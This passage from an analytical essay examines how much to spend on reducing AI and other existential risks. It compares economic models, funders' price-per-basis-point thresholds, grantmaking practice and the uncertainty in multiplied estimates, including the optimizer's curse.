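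Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption, at the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is about 1.8%.

For the full calculation, Jones assumes a curve that links spending to risk:

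**δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)**

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. Jones sets α by choosing ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

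| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
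| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input uniformly from a range: 0–2% for the starting risk, 0–1 for φ, 0–0.99 for ξ, $5–15 million for the value of life and 5–20 years for the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

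### The assumed effectiveness

Jones's model represents the effectiveness of research through φ and ξ, which are both assumptions. Nobody has measured what fraction of the risk spending could remove, or what spending a year's GDP would achieve. Both parameters also cover more than research, since Jones's Covid comparison counts lost economic activity as spending and the paper's possible strategies include slowing AI down. So even a correct ξ would not be an estimate of how effective alignment research is.

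The best budget is much smaller when effectiveness is low. Cutting φ from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it from 15.8% to 5.9%, and it is zero if φ is 0.1, ξ is 0.1, or the starting risk is 0.1%. Very effective spending also lowers the budget, from 15.8% to 12.5% when ξ is 0.8, because less money then achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

The simulations can't show how likely the ineffective cases are, because Jones chose the ranges. ξ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.99, so it falls below 0.1 only about a tenth of the time. Someone who doesn't know ξ to within a factor of ten might prefer a log-uniform distribution, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of difficulty. With a log-uniform distribution from 0.001 to 0.99, ξ would fall below 0.1 two-thirds of the time, and many more runs would end in zero spending.

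### Jones's baseline in basis points

The slides that Jones presented in August 2025 state the baseline in one line: spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at a little over $310 billion, so a year's GDP is about $31 trillion, or 31,000 billions. The conversion is

**25 basis points ÷ 31,000 = 0.0008 basis points per $1 billion**

Hazem's original inputs gave 0.13 basis points per $1 billion, about 160 times as much, and the logarithmic curve for a field of 2,000 people gave 43 basis points. Part of the gap arises because Jones's curve is almost straight at the start, so the first billion dollars achieves little more than the average billion. The model therefore does not account for the possibility that a small field has many cheap opportunities.

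If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.0008 basis points, however, the spending fails Jones's test. Lowering the risk by 25 basis points would save about 825,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation and cost $31 trillion. That is $38 million per life, nearly four times the value he places on a life.

The spending is optimal in the model anyway because the calculation appears to include ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. It removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years' GDP at the model's own value of life. If the calculation included all ten years of costs, the best spending in the baseline case would be zero, and it would rise above zero only if the starting risk were above about 2.4%. At a starting risk of 5%, the median that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best share would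 be 8.3% of GDP.

Large budgets can therefore still make sense, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than the baseline assumes. Reducing the risk by one basis point would save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion at $10 million each, so spending pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 0.003 basis points per $1 billion. Hazem's original inputs imply a reduction more than 40 times that large. The estimates for today's small field are little help in judging whether the next $300 billion would reduce risk as much per dollar as the next $1 billion.

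### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures the US government could take over ten years to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

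They choose cautious values for everything else. If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

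The package's estimated reduction in risk is 0.025 basis points per $1 billion. This is about 30 times Jones's figure, but it applies to a catastrophe that humanity might survive. The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is again a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

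The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of life. US health analysts often use a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life, which Shulman and Thornley consider outdated. At $100,000, the package is worth about $412 billion and barely passes. At $50,000, it would be worth half that and fail, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if that spending achieved nothing. Using the cautious values, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of such a catastrophe by about 0.15 basis points.

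Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on this kind of argument instead of one about future generations. Taking the value of all future people seriously could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on an online forum, cited Jones's paper as evidence that the US should spend thousands of times more than the roughly $100 million spent on AI safety worldwide in 2024. A commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times less than $10 million, and the benefit is far more certain.

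The reply was that Jones is addressing policymakers, so he follows the practice of government cost-benefit analysis and values only American lives. How much this matters is clear from the cost per life under several of the estimates, before any discounting:

| Spending | Cost per American life saved | Cost per life saved anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, one year's GDP | $38 million | $1.6 million |
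| Shulman and Thornley's package | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| Hazem's original inputs | $230,000 | $9,600 |
| Charities recommended by GiveWell | – | $5,000 |
| Logarithmic curve, field of 2,000 people | $700 | $29 |

A donor who cares equally about people everywhere should accept the objection unless research is more effective than Hazem's original inputs imply. But the objection doesn't apply to a US agency that already pays up to $10 million to save an American life on the roads, because the agency isn't choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. By its own standard, it should fund everything in the first column except Jones's baseline, which would also meet that standard if the agency valued foreign lives as highly as American ones.

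### Models that give other answers

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Society should accept a risk of at most 0.28% under their preferred degree of risk aversion, but up to 45% under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction.

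The 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption about how far people's consumption today exceeds the minimum needed to stay alive. The published results match a model in which people consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so they are already close to the highest possible satisfaction and have almost nothing to gain from growth. If they consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9%.

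Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society should pay if it cannot stop AI. Under logarithmic utility, it should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at 30% growth, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. They conclude that the world colossally underinvests in alignment research. But they assume the payment removes all of the risk, so the calculation doesn't account for how effective the research is. By the same formula, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth about 19% of consumption, but the model doesn't estimate what that reduction would cost.

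*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the greater the risk of extinction, the less people will invest in preventing it. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. Someone who cares about their descendants can offset the risk of their own death by having children, but not the risk of extinction. In the model, the yearly discount rate for a family of constant size equals the yearly extinction risk. Raising that risk from 0.1% to 1% cuts the family's expected future from about 1,000 years to 100, which makes surviving any particular danger less valuable.

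This conflicts with Jones less than it appears to. In his model, spending reduces a single danger, so a larger danger justifies more spending, while Growiec and Prettner describe a risk that continues every year. The effect is also much weaker for people who count only their own lives. A 1% risk every year shortens 40 remaining years to about 33 on average, which would lower Jones's value of life by less than a fifth.

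*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) instead questions the starting risk, objecting that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses effectiveness by treating the productivity of safety research as unknown. In its model, developers build up safety knowledge using computing power that could otherwise make AI more capable, so the cost of the research includes the progress they give up.

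## How funders make and use such estimates

A government can ask whether a safety programme is worth its cost. A foundation that cares about the long-run future will nearly always find that it is, because it values avoiding a catastrophe at far more than all the money it has. Its harder problem is deciding how much a project must reduce risk per dollar to be worth funding now, when the same money could go to another project or be saved for later.

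One way to set this threshold is to estimate how much good the foundation's last dollar will do. If the foundation funds the best opportunities first, its last dollar does the least good, and every dollar granted today leaves one fewer to spend at the end. The foundation should therefore fund every opportunity that does more good per dollar than its last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

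### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described such an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether its work on the long-run future could absorb a very large budget. Its global health staff could fall back on GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and could take billions with little loss of effectiveness. Cotra looked for a similar option in existential risk and chose biosecurity, where research is expensive and many scientists already work.

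The money would pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses, for stockpiles, and for tools to identify a new pathogen on the spot. The aim was to cut the time between finding a virus and starting to distribute a vaccine or drug, from between several months and a year to a month or less. Cotra assumed that the world would develop this ability eventually, so the spending only brings it forward:

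**risk averted = years gained × yearly existential risk from pandemics × share of that risk removed**

As an invented example, gaining one year when the yearly risk is 2 basis points, and removing half of that risk, averts 1 basis point. Cotra estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved but did not give the inputs. That is $20 billion per basis point (one ten-thousandth of a world), or 0.05 basis points per $1 billion. Counting only people now alive, it is about $25,000 per life saved, five times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life.

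Cotra meant the figure to be conservative and thought that work on AI was more cost-effective. The figure is a lower limit on what a funder's last dollar could achieve, so funders can use it only to reject projects. If biosecurity can always use more money at 0.05 basis points per $1 billion, no project below that rate deserves funding. But funding a project that achieves 0.5 might still be a mistake, since the funder's last dollar might achieve a rate of 2 elsewhere. To approve a grant with confidence, a funder needs an upper limit on that rate.

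The estimate did not change Open Philanthropy's immediate spending, because staff were already finding fewer good projects than they wanted. By early 2021 Cotra was trying to estimate how much the last dollar spent would reduce AI risk (Cotra 2021, *AMA*). The plan was to imagine ten projects that could each use a tenth of the money. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the best AI opportunities would probably come five or ten years before transformative AI. That window has already passed on Patel's forecast and opens around 2030 on Erdil's.

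### Prices for a basis point

Later in 2021, Linch Zhang asked readers of an online forum how much the effective altruism movement should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. The answers to *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) are the main public collection of such prices.

| Who | Price of one basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | Where the figure comes from |
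|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $20 billion | 0.05 | Faster responses to pandemics |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | 0.3 | Saving 7 billion people at $5,000 each |
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | 1 | Gut estimate |
| William Kiely | $34–340 million | 3–29 | Assumed advantage over global health grants |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | 6.5 | Effect of the movement losing $2 billion |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million | 10 | A project that people had come to think worth funding |
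| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25–50 million | 20–40 | The sum at which a trade feels even |

Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million if the estimate was resilient, leaned towards paying $300 million when a grant was urgent, and leaned against $1 billion. These amounts apply to reducing any kind of existential risk, which Zhang defined to include any catastrophe that permanently destroys more than half of the future's value.

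Skade's method comes closest to measuring the effect of the last dollar spent. Skade supposed that the movement had $50 billion and that existential risk over the next century was 10%. Losing all the money would raise the risk to 17%, and losing $2 billion would raise it to 10.13%. Reducing risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) therefore costs an average of $71 million across the whole $50 billion, but $154 million across the last $2 billion. All the percentages are guesses, but guessing them for several sizes of loss at least ensures that the estimates reflect diminishing returns.

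Khorton's figure is instead the value of a basis point to someone who counts only people now alive. Another respondent, Nuño Sempere, multiplied the population by a yearly willingness to pay per person, then divided by a discount rate. He got $70 billion with one set of inputs and $100 trillion with another, mostly because the second set used a discount rate of 0.01% instead of 5%. A world government might pay such amounts if it had no cheaper option. A foundation with a few billion dollars should pay much less, because it can buy the same reduction for less elsewhere.

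Kiely said his own method was wrong. He started from another person's expectation that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. Reducing risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through global health would cost $3.4 billion at $4,250 per life, so the fund would achieve the same reduction for $34–340 million. The calculation only converts the original expectation into dollars per basis point.

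Stein-Perlman first answered $50 million, then asked whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million away from existing work in exchange for one basis point. The answer was no, and this rewording of the question led Stein-Perlman to lower the estimate for well-directed money to $25 million within a few minutes.

*Thresholds 1 What does good look like for longtermism*, by the charity evaluator SoGive, later collected these answers and a few others. It found a median of $1 billion per basis point and tentatively adopted that figure, in pounds, as a standard. One basis point per $1 billion is slightly below the 1.5 basis points at which a project would be ten times as good as malaria nets. But the median mixes prices with valuations as high as Sempere's, and the respondents could read one another's answers. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the original numbers were off the cuff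 and that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower. He also warned that people building on the numbers could start an information cascade, in which each new estimate seems to confirm the last.

A commenter on SoGive's post thought that efforts to slow AI down could easily reduce existential risk by a basis point for $1 million. At that rate, the first $1 billion would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. This is 20,000 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Cotra's figure implies.

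### One estimate, two denominators

Even when people agree on how much risk a project removes, they can disagree about what it costs. A model of reforming powerful institutions implied that a programme aimed at the Executive Office of the US President would lower existential risk by 0.135 percentage points (13.5 basis points), after excluding the 40% of the improvement that would have happened anyway.

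A reader saw $100 million a year in the summary and a period of a century in the spreadsheet, and concluded that the programme would cost $10 billion. At that cost, the estimated 13.5 basis points come to 1.35 per $1 billion. One of the model's makers replied that the estimate was for a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, with effects that lasted a century, which gives 135 basis points per $1 billion. The yearly figure in the summary described a funder working on several institutions.

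A careful reader had misread an estimate as roughly one hundredth of the figure its makers gave. The lower figure was well within the range of answers Zhang had collected, so comparing it with other people's estimates would not have exposed the mistake. The model's makers also asked people not to rely on its absolute numbers, because they had built it to rank institutions.

### How Open Philanthropy calculates

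Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave a detailed account of its arithmetic in *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025). The account covers its global health and wellbeing teams, which are separate from those that fund work on AI. Their threshold is that each dollar should do as much good as giving slightly over $2,000 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. They value a DALY at $100,000, so a health grant passes if it averts one for less than about $50.

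One example is a $320,000 grant to test whether a statin, a cheap cholesterol drug, helps people with tuberculosis. Staff multiplied the following:

- 5.5 million people in treatment by the time the drug could be ready, of whom 60% would take it;
- a fall in mortality from 6% to 5.4%, which would save about 19,900 lives a year;
- 27 DALYs per death, for a total value of $54 billion a year;
- one year gained, because the grant would make the treatment available sooner;
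- a 40% chance that the trials succeed.

They then divided by $7 million, the cost of all the remaining research and rollout, and got a return of about 3,000. Dividing by the $320,000 grant alone would have given a return of over 67,000, so the choice of denominator matters more than any of the judgements in the list.

Estimates for tuberculosis have the same structure as those for alignment research, but doctors already know how many tuberculosis patients die. Nobody has a comparable figure for the starting risk from AI, or knows what fraction of that risk a successful method would remove.

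Staff also test their calculations with pessimistic inputs. A grant to develop a cheaper way of detecting lead in paint had an estimated return of 6,500, which stayed above 2,000 when they set any one input to the bottom of its range. However, the return falls to about 650 if the chance of success, the number of countries that adopt the method, the two reductions in leaded paint and the share of credit are all at the bottom of their ranges.

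Open Philanthropy does not let the calculation decide. Staff also consider a grantee's leadership and record, and benefits that are hard to quantify.

### A billion dollars of AI grants

Coefficient Giving made about $400 million of publicly listed AI safety grants in 2025 and expects to make around $1 billion in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. With the other large funders, the expected total is roughly $1.8 billion, including some double counting. By a rough count in March, 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate such grants, so each would direct $30–60 million a year on average.

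It is less clear how much calculation guides this money than it is for global health. In 2021 Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the staff working on present-day problems used quantitative estimates far more than those working on the long-run future, who spent most of their effort finding anyone suitable to fund. Coefficient Giving's AI staff have since written that they turn down organisations that could use more money well but would fall below a bar for expected return. They evidently compare grants by expected effect, but in those discussions they have not said where the bar lies or whether they measure it in basis points. Somebody there has probably tried to measure it that way, given Cotra's work on the last dollar.

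If the 2,000 threshold applied to AI, it would be easy to pass. Even if a funder counts just 40 more years of life for each person now alive, $1 billion would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by only about 0.6 basis points to avert DALYs at $50 each. A funder with better options for its AI budget would presumably set a higher threshold.

The shortage of grantmakers complicates any such bar. Coefficient Giving says that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when it fails to hire someone, the money usually goes unspent for another year. When staff time is scarcer than money, ranking grants by risk reduction per dollar can give the wrong order. Suppose a grantmaker could spend a month on ten grants of $200,000 that each avert 0.5 microdooms, or on one grant of $20 million that averts 20. The large grant would avert four times as much risk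 for the same month's work, even though the small grants are two and a half times as effective per dollar.

A critic who has evaluated grants for another funder disputed that the shortage is real, naming five established organisations that could each take an extra $10 million with little investigation. Coefficient Giving replied that some such groups want a wider range of donors, some are waiting for a review, and others would spend the extra money on work below its funding bar. The last reason is hard for outsiders to assess without knowing the bar.

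### Ranking grants without basis points

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, uses a method that avoids absolute estimates. Its evaluators give each applicant a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. Money goes wherever the next dollar has the highest value.

Suppose the first dollar to applicant A is worth 10 units and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million, while for applicant B it starts at 6 units and reaches zero at $2 million. A funder with $1 million gets the most value by giving about $540,000 to A and $460,000 to B, at which point the last dollar to each is worth 4.6 units. The curves and the budget determine this value, so the funder doesn't have to choose it in advance. Doubling the budget halves it to 2.3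 units.

Multiplying every curve by ten would leave the grants unchanged, so evaluators can agree on an allocation without agreeing on how much any of it lowers existential risk. But the curves cannot show whether the funder should spend the whole budget on something else or keep some of it for next year. A commenter asked SoGive why a funder would need a threshold when it could fund projects from best to worst until the money ran out. The main reason is that the funder may want to save some of the money for later.

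Evidence about the Long-Term Future Fund's bar is second-hand. One of its grantmakers informally gave Zhang numbers similar to Zhang's, and Kiely's range is based on what an outsider expected of the fund's grants. Most of those grants are between $5,000 and $200,000. At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, a $50,000 grant has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 20 million. Zhang did not know how anyone could robustly estimate such a small effect, except where the risk itself is fairly well known, as with asteroids.

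### Checking the forecasts

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* notes that nobody can run a randomised trial on whether the world survives. It recommends looking at intermediate results instead, and reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps needed for the impact. For the lead grant, Open Philanthropy similarly credited the method's developers with 10% of the benefit and itself with 80% of that.

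Funders can check forecasts about intermediate results. Open Philanthropy considers forecasters well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If staff gave that chance to 70 grant milestones, such as a new group publishing its first safety evaluation, about 21 should happen, with a standard error of about four. A funder that makes more than 200 AI grants a year could collect enough forecasts to test this quickly. Good calibration would show that its staff can predict what grantees will do, but they would still be guessing how many basis points those achievements take off the probability of catastrophe.

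The tuberculosis grant shows how much an estimate can change before there are any results. More than a year later, Open Philanthropy thought it should have given the trials a 30% chance of success instead of 40%, expected the grant to save three years instead of one, and allowed 18 years for widespread adoption instead of 8. It said the changes would raise the return overall. Applying them to its formula, with tuberculosis cases falling by 2% a year, gives a return of about 5,700 instead of 3,000. This admission of error is useful, but it replaces one set of forecasts with another and doesn't show that either was accurate.

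For AI grants, Coefficient Giving gives examples of success. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Critics can point to the grant to OpenAI, which one of them considers terrible in hindsight. Examples picked by either side cannot show how well the grants did on average, and a former grantmaker says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish.

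### Judgment or calculation

The MATS grant is a good argument for relying on judgment. A calculation in 2019 would have required estimating the chance that a summer programme would grow about twentyfold, and any figure would have been arbitrary. Knowing the organisers gave a grantmaker better information than the formula could use. Much of grantmaking is now finding founders for projects that do not yet exist, and the choice of person may matter more than anything a model includes. SoGive found no clearly reliable way to estimate how much risk a single project removes, so it suggests applying thresholds to broad categories of work.

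Grantmakers who rely on judgment and never name a price for reducing risk still pay one, and may pay very different prices without noticing. Writing down a number let Stein-Perlman discover that the first answer was double what it should have been, and let the institutional model's reader and makers discover that they disagreed a hundredfold about cost. Relying on judgment also tends to favour people grantmakers already know, and it leaves rejected applicants and other donors with nothing specific to dispute.

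The two approaches suit different decisions. A funder deciding whether to put another $100 million into alignment research, biosecurity or savings has no common unit for comparing them unless it calculates. For a $50,000 grant, the uncertainty in any estimate is much larger than the difference between good applicants, so the time is better spent talking to them. Coefficient Giving's AI grants mostly fall between these sizes and averaged nearly $2 million in 2025. At that size, a rough calculation costs little compared with the grant, and its most useful products are milestones that staff can check a year later.

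## Putting the estimate together and testing how much it depends on its inputs

Suppose a donor is considering funding a five-year, $50 million research agenda to develop a method for detecting when an AI system is hiding its aims. The inputs below are invented, and each is conditional on the ones above it.

| Step | Input | Reduction in risk so far, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Addressable risk | 10% | 1,000 |
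| The research succeeds | 5% | 50 |
| The method is ready in time | 60% | 30 |
| Developers adopt it | 50% | 15 |
| Share of the addressable risk it then removes | 10% | 1.5 |
| Nobody else would have found it in time | 30% | 0.45 |

The agenda lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.45 basis points, or 45 microdooms. At a cost of $50 million, this is 9 basis points per $1 billion. A project would be ten times as good as malaria nets at 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, and the agenda achieves six times that. It falls slightly short of the 10 basis points per $1 billion that Linch Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point would require.

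### One input at a time

The estimate is a product, so doubling any input doubles the result. One input matters more than another only if its plausible range is wider. The next table shows the result, in basis points per $1 billion, when one input changes at a time.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressable risk | 0.06% | 0.05 | 12.5% | 11 |
| Success | 0.4% | 0.7 | 7% | 13 |
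| In time | 12% | 1.8 | 75% | 11 |
| Adoption | 1% | 0.2 | 80% | 14 |
| Share of risk removed | 1% | 0.9 | 30% | 27 |
| Nobody else would have found it | 10% | 3 | 60% | 18 |

Most of these values come from earlier steps. The addressable risks are half the median forecasts of the sceptical group and of the 2026 summit. Cotton-Barratt's formula, with an upper limit of $1 trillion, gives a 7% chance of success if the agenda has already received $50 million and 0.4% if it has received $2 billion. The timing figures are for a five-year agenda on the Erdil and Patel curves. The 1% for adoption comes from the earlier case in which five developers decide independently and all must adopt the method.

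Four of the six low values would each, alone, take the agenda below 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, while no high value more than triples the result. The original inputs are therefore mostly near the optimistic end of their ranges, which is easy to miss because none of them looks extreme. The table also leaves out the possibility that the research backfires. If the method falsely reassured developers and raised the addressable risk by 3%, the result would be −2.7.

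### Errors that occur together

Several inputs are probably wrong at once. Suppose each of the six has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a factor of 3 becomes ln 3, or about 1.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. For six inputs it is √6 × 1.1, or about 2.7, which corresponds to a factor of e^2.7, or about 15. If all six errors always went the same way, the combined error would be a factor of 3^6, or 729.

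For anything in between, with the same correlation ρ between every pair of errors,

**combined factor = 3^√(6 × (1 + 5ρ))**

| Correlation between errors | Combined factor | Range around 9 basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.6 to 130 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 0.2 to 400 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 0.06 to 1,400 |
| 1 | 729 | 0.01 to 6,600 |

Even a weak correlation triples the combined factor. The upper ends of the wider ranges are too high, because two of the inputs are probabilities of 60% and 50%, which cannot triple. Setting those two to 100% and tripling the other four gives 2,430. This limit does not affect the lower ends of the ranges.

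A threefold error in the starting risk is mild. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Some of the errors are almost certainly correlated, because several inputs depend on how difficult alignment is. If it is harder than the donor thinks, the research is less likely to succeed and more likely to finish too late. A method that does work will probably have a higher alignment tax, which makes developers less willing to adopt it, and it may remove less of the risk. The date of advanced AI has a similar effect. If AI comes early, there is less time to develop the method, and developers in a close race have less patience for it.

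But difficulty also raises the addressable risk and makes it less likely that somebody else will find the method. If these two errors always went in one direction and the other four went in the opposite direction, the two would cancel two of the four. The remaining two would give a factor of 3 × 3, or 9, which is smaller than the 15 for independent errors. A correlation can therefore widen or narrow the range, depending on its sign.

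Correlation between the inputs changes the average estimate as well as the range. In the next example, alignment is equally likely to be moderately hard or very hard, and each input averages to its value in the original estimate.

| | Moderately hard | Very hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressable risk | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Success | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| In time | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Adoption | 80% | 20% | 50% |
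| Basis points per $1 billion | 19 | 0.5 | 10 |

The average of the two results is 10, close to the original 9. If the addressable risk were 10% in both cases, the average would be almost 20, because success, timing and adoption would all be high together and nothing would offset them. Nearly all the value comes from the moderately hard case, so the donor should mostly ask what the agenda would achieve in that case.

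### What a simulation adds

A Monte Carlo simulation extends this from two cases to thousands. In each run, the software can draw a difficulty for alignment and a date for advanced AI, then draw the six inputs from ranges that depend on both. This accounts for correlations among the inputs, but only those the modeler has thought of.

The average result can be far above that of a typical run. Suppose that the six original inputs are averages, that their errors are independent and log-normal, and that each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of its median. (For simplicity, this ignores the 100% limit on probabilities.) Each median is then 20% below its average. Multiplying the six inputs compounds this gap, so the average result is still 9 but the median is only 2.4. About 79% of runs fall below the average, and the top tenth of runs account for almost two-thirds of it. If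 the six inputs were medians instead, the median result would be 9 and the average 34. A reader who doesn't know whether the inputs are averages or medians can therefore misjudge the result by a factor of almost four.

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* found a much larger gap. Bates asked 42 people for probabilities at six steps similar to Carlsmith's premises, and their average answers multiply to an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one drawn at random for each step. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%. A single low answer is enough to make the product small, because the other answers can't exceed 100% to compensate.

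Bates presents 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk, but a donor calculating an expected reduction needs the ordinary average, as when combining the sceptical and concerned forecasts. Bates's spread is also a spread of opinion, and mixing answers from different people loses the correlations between each person's answers. For example, somebody who expects alignment to be hard probably also expects a misaligned system to be hard to contain. Bates acknowledges that the method is very brittle when inputs are correlated.

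The simulation is more useful for finding which inputs separate low-risk results from high-risk ones. In Bates's detailed results, one of the most informative inputs was whether an AI that had begun to seek power could disempower humanity. By contrast, nearly everyone agreed that developers would have strong incentives to build AI capable of seeking power, so more research on those incentives would change the estimate little.

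The donor can do a rough version of this without a simulation, using the ranges from the one-at-a-time table. If the errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, each input's share of the uncertainty is proportional to the square of ln(high ÷ low). Addressable risk accounts for 39% of the uncertainty, adoption for 26%, the share of risk removed for 16% and success for 11%. Timing and the chance that nobody else would have found the method contribute less than 5% each. The high end of the combined range is about 5,500 times the low end. Knowing the addressable risk exactly would cut that ratio to 850, while knowing the timing exactly would cut it only to 4,500.

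Because the outcome here is a change in probability, the average is much more stable than in the 2023 cross-cause model.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Donors usually compare several agendas and fund the one that looks best. This selection biases the chosen agenda's estimate upward, even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. An agenda usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

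Suppose three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the option with the highest estimate is chosen, its value will be overestimated by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the overestimate is around 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce it. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. These figures come from *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

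Errors in estimates of alignment research multiply together, which makes the curse worse. If an error stays within a factor of 15 nine times out of ten, its standard deviation is about a factor of 5. If the donor compared three equally good agendas, the one with the highest estimate would typically look four times as good as it is. With 30 agendas, it would look about 26 times as good.

The optimizer's curse also biases the choice towards the least certain options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects came from the same distribution, but half had estimates with errors four times as large as the others. One of these more speculative charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and in most of those cases a better-evidenced charity was the better choice. Always choosing the well-evidenced charity with the highest estimate saved nearly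 twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries about the same error when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers.

The starting risk may be too high for the same reason. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* describes a simulation in which someone ranks 100 threats using estimates that are within a factor of 100 of the true risk about two-thirds of the time. The median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was about 60,000-fold. A reader objected that the model let the true risks differ by only about a factor of 100 while the errors covered eight orders of magnitude, which largely determines the result. With a wider spread of true risks and smaller errors, the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. People who estimate only the risk from AI aren't choosing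 from a list, but they may have picked AI because others ranked it first. The size of the effect is guesswork because nobody knows how true existential risks are distributed.

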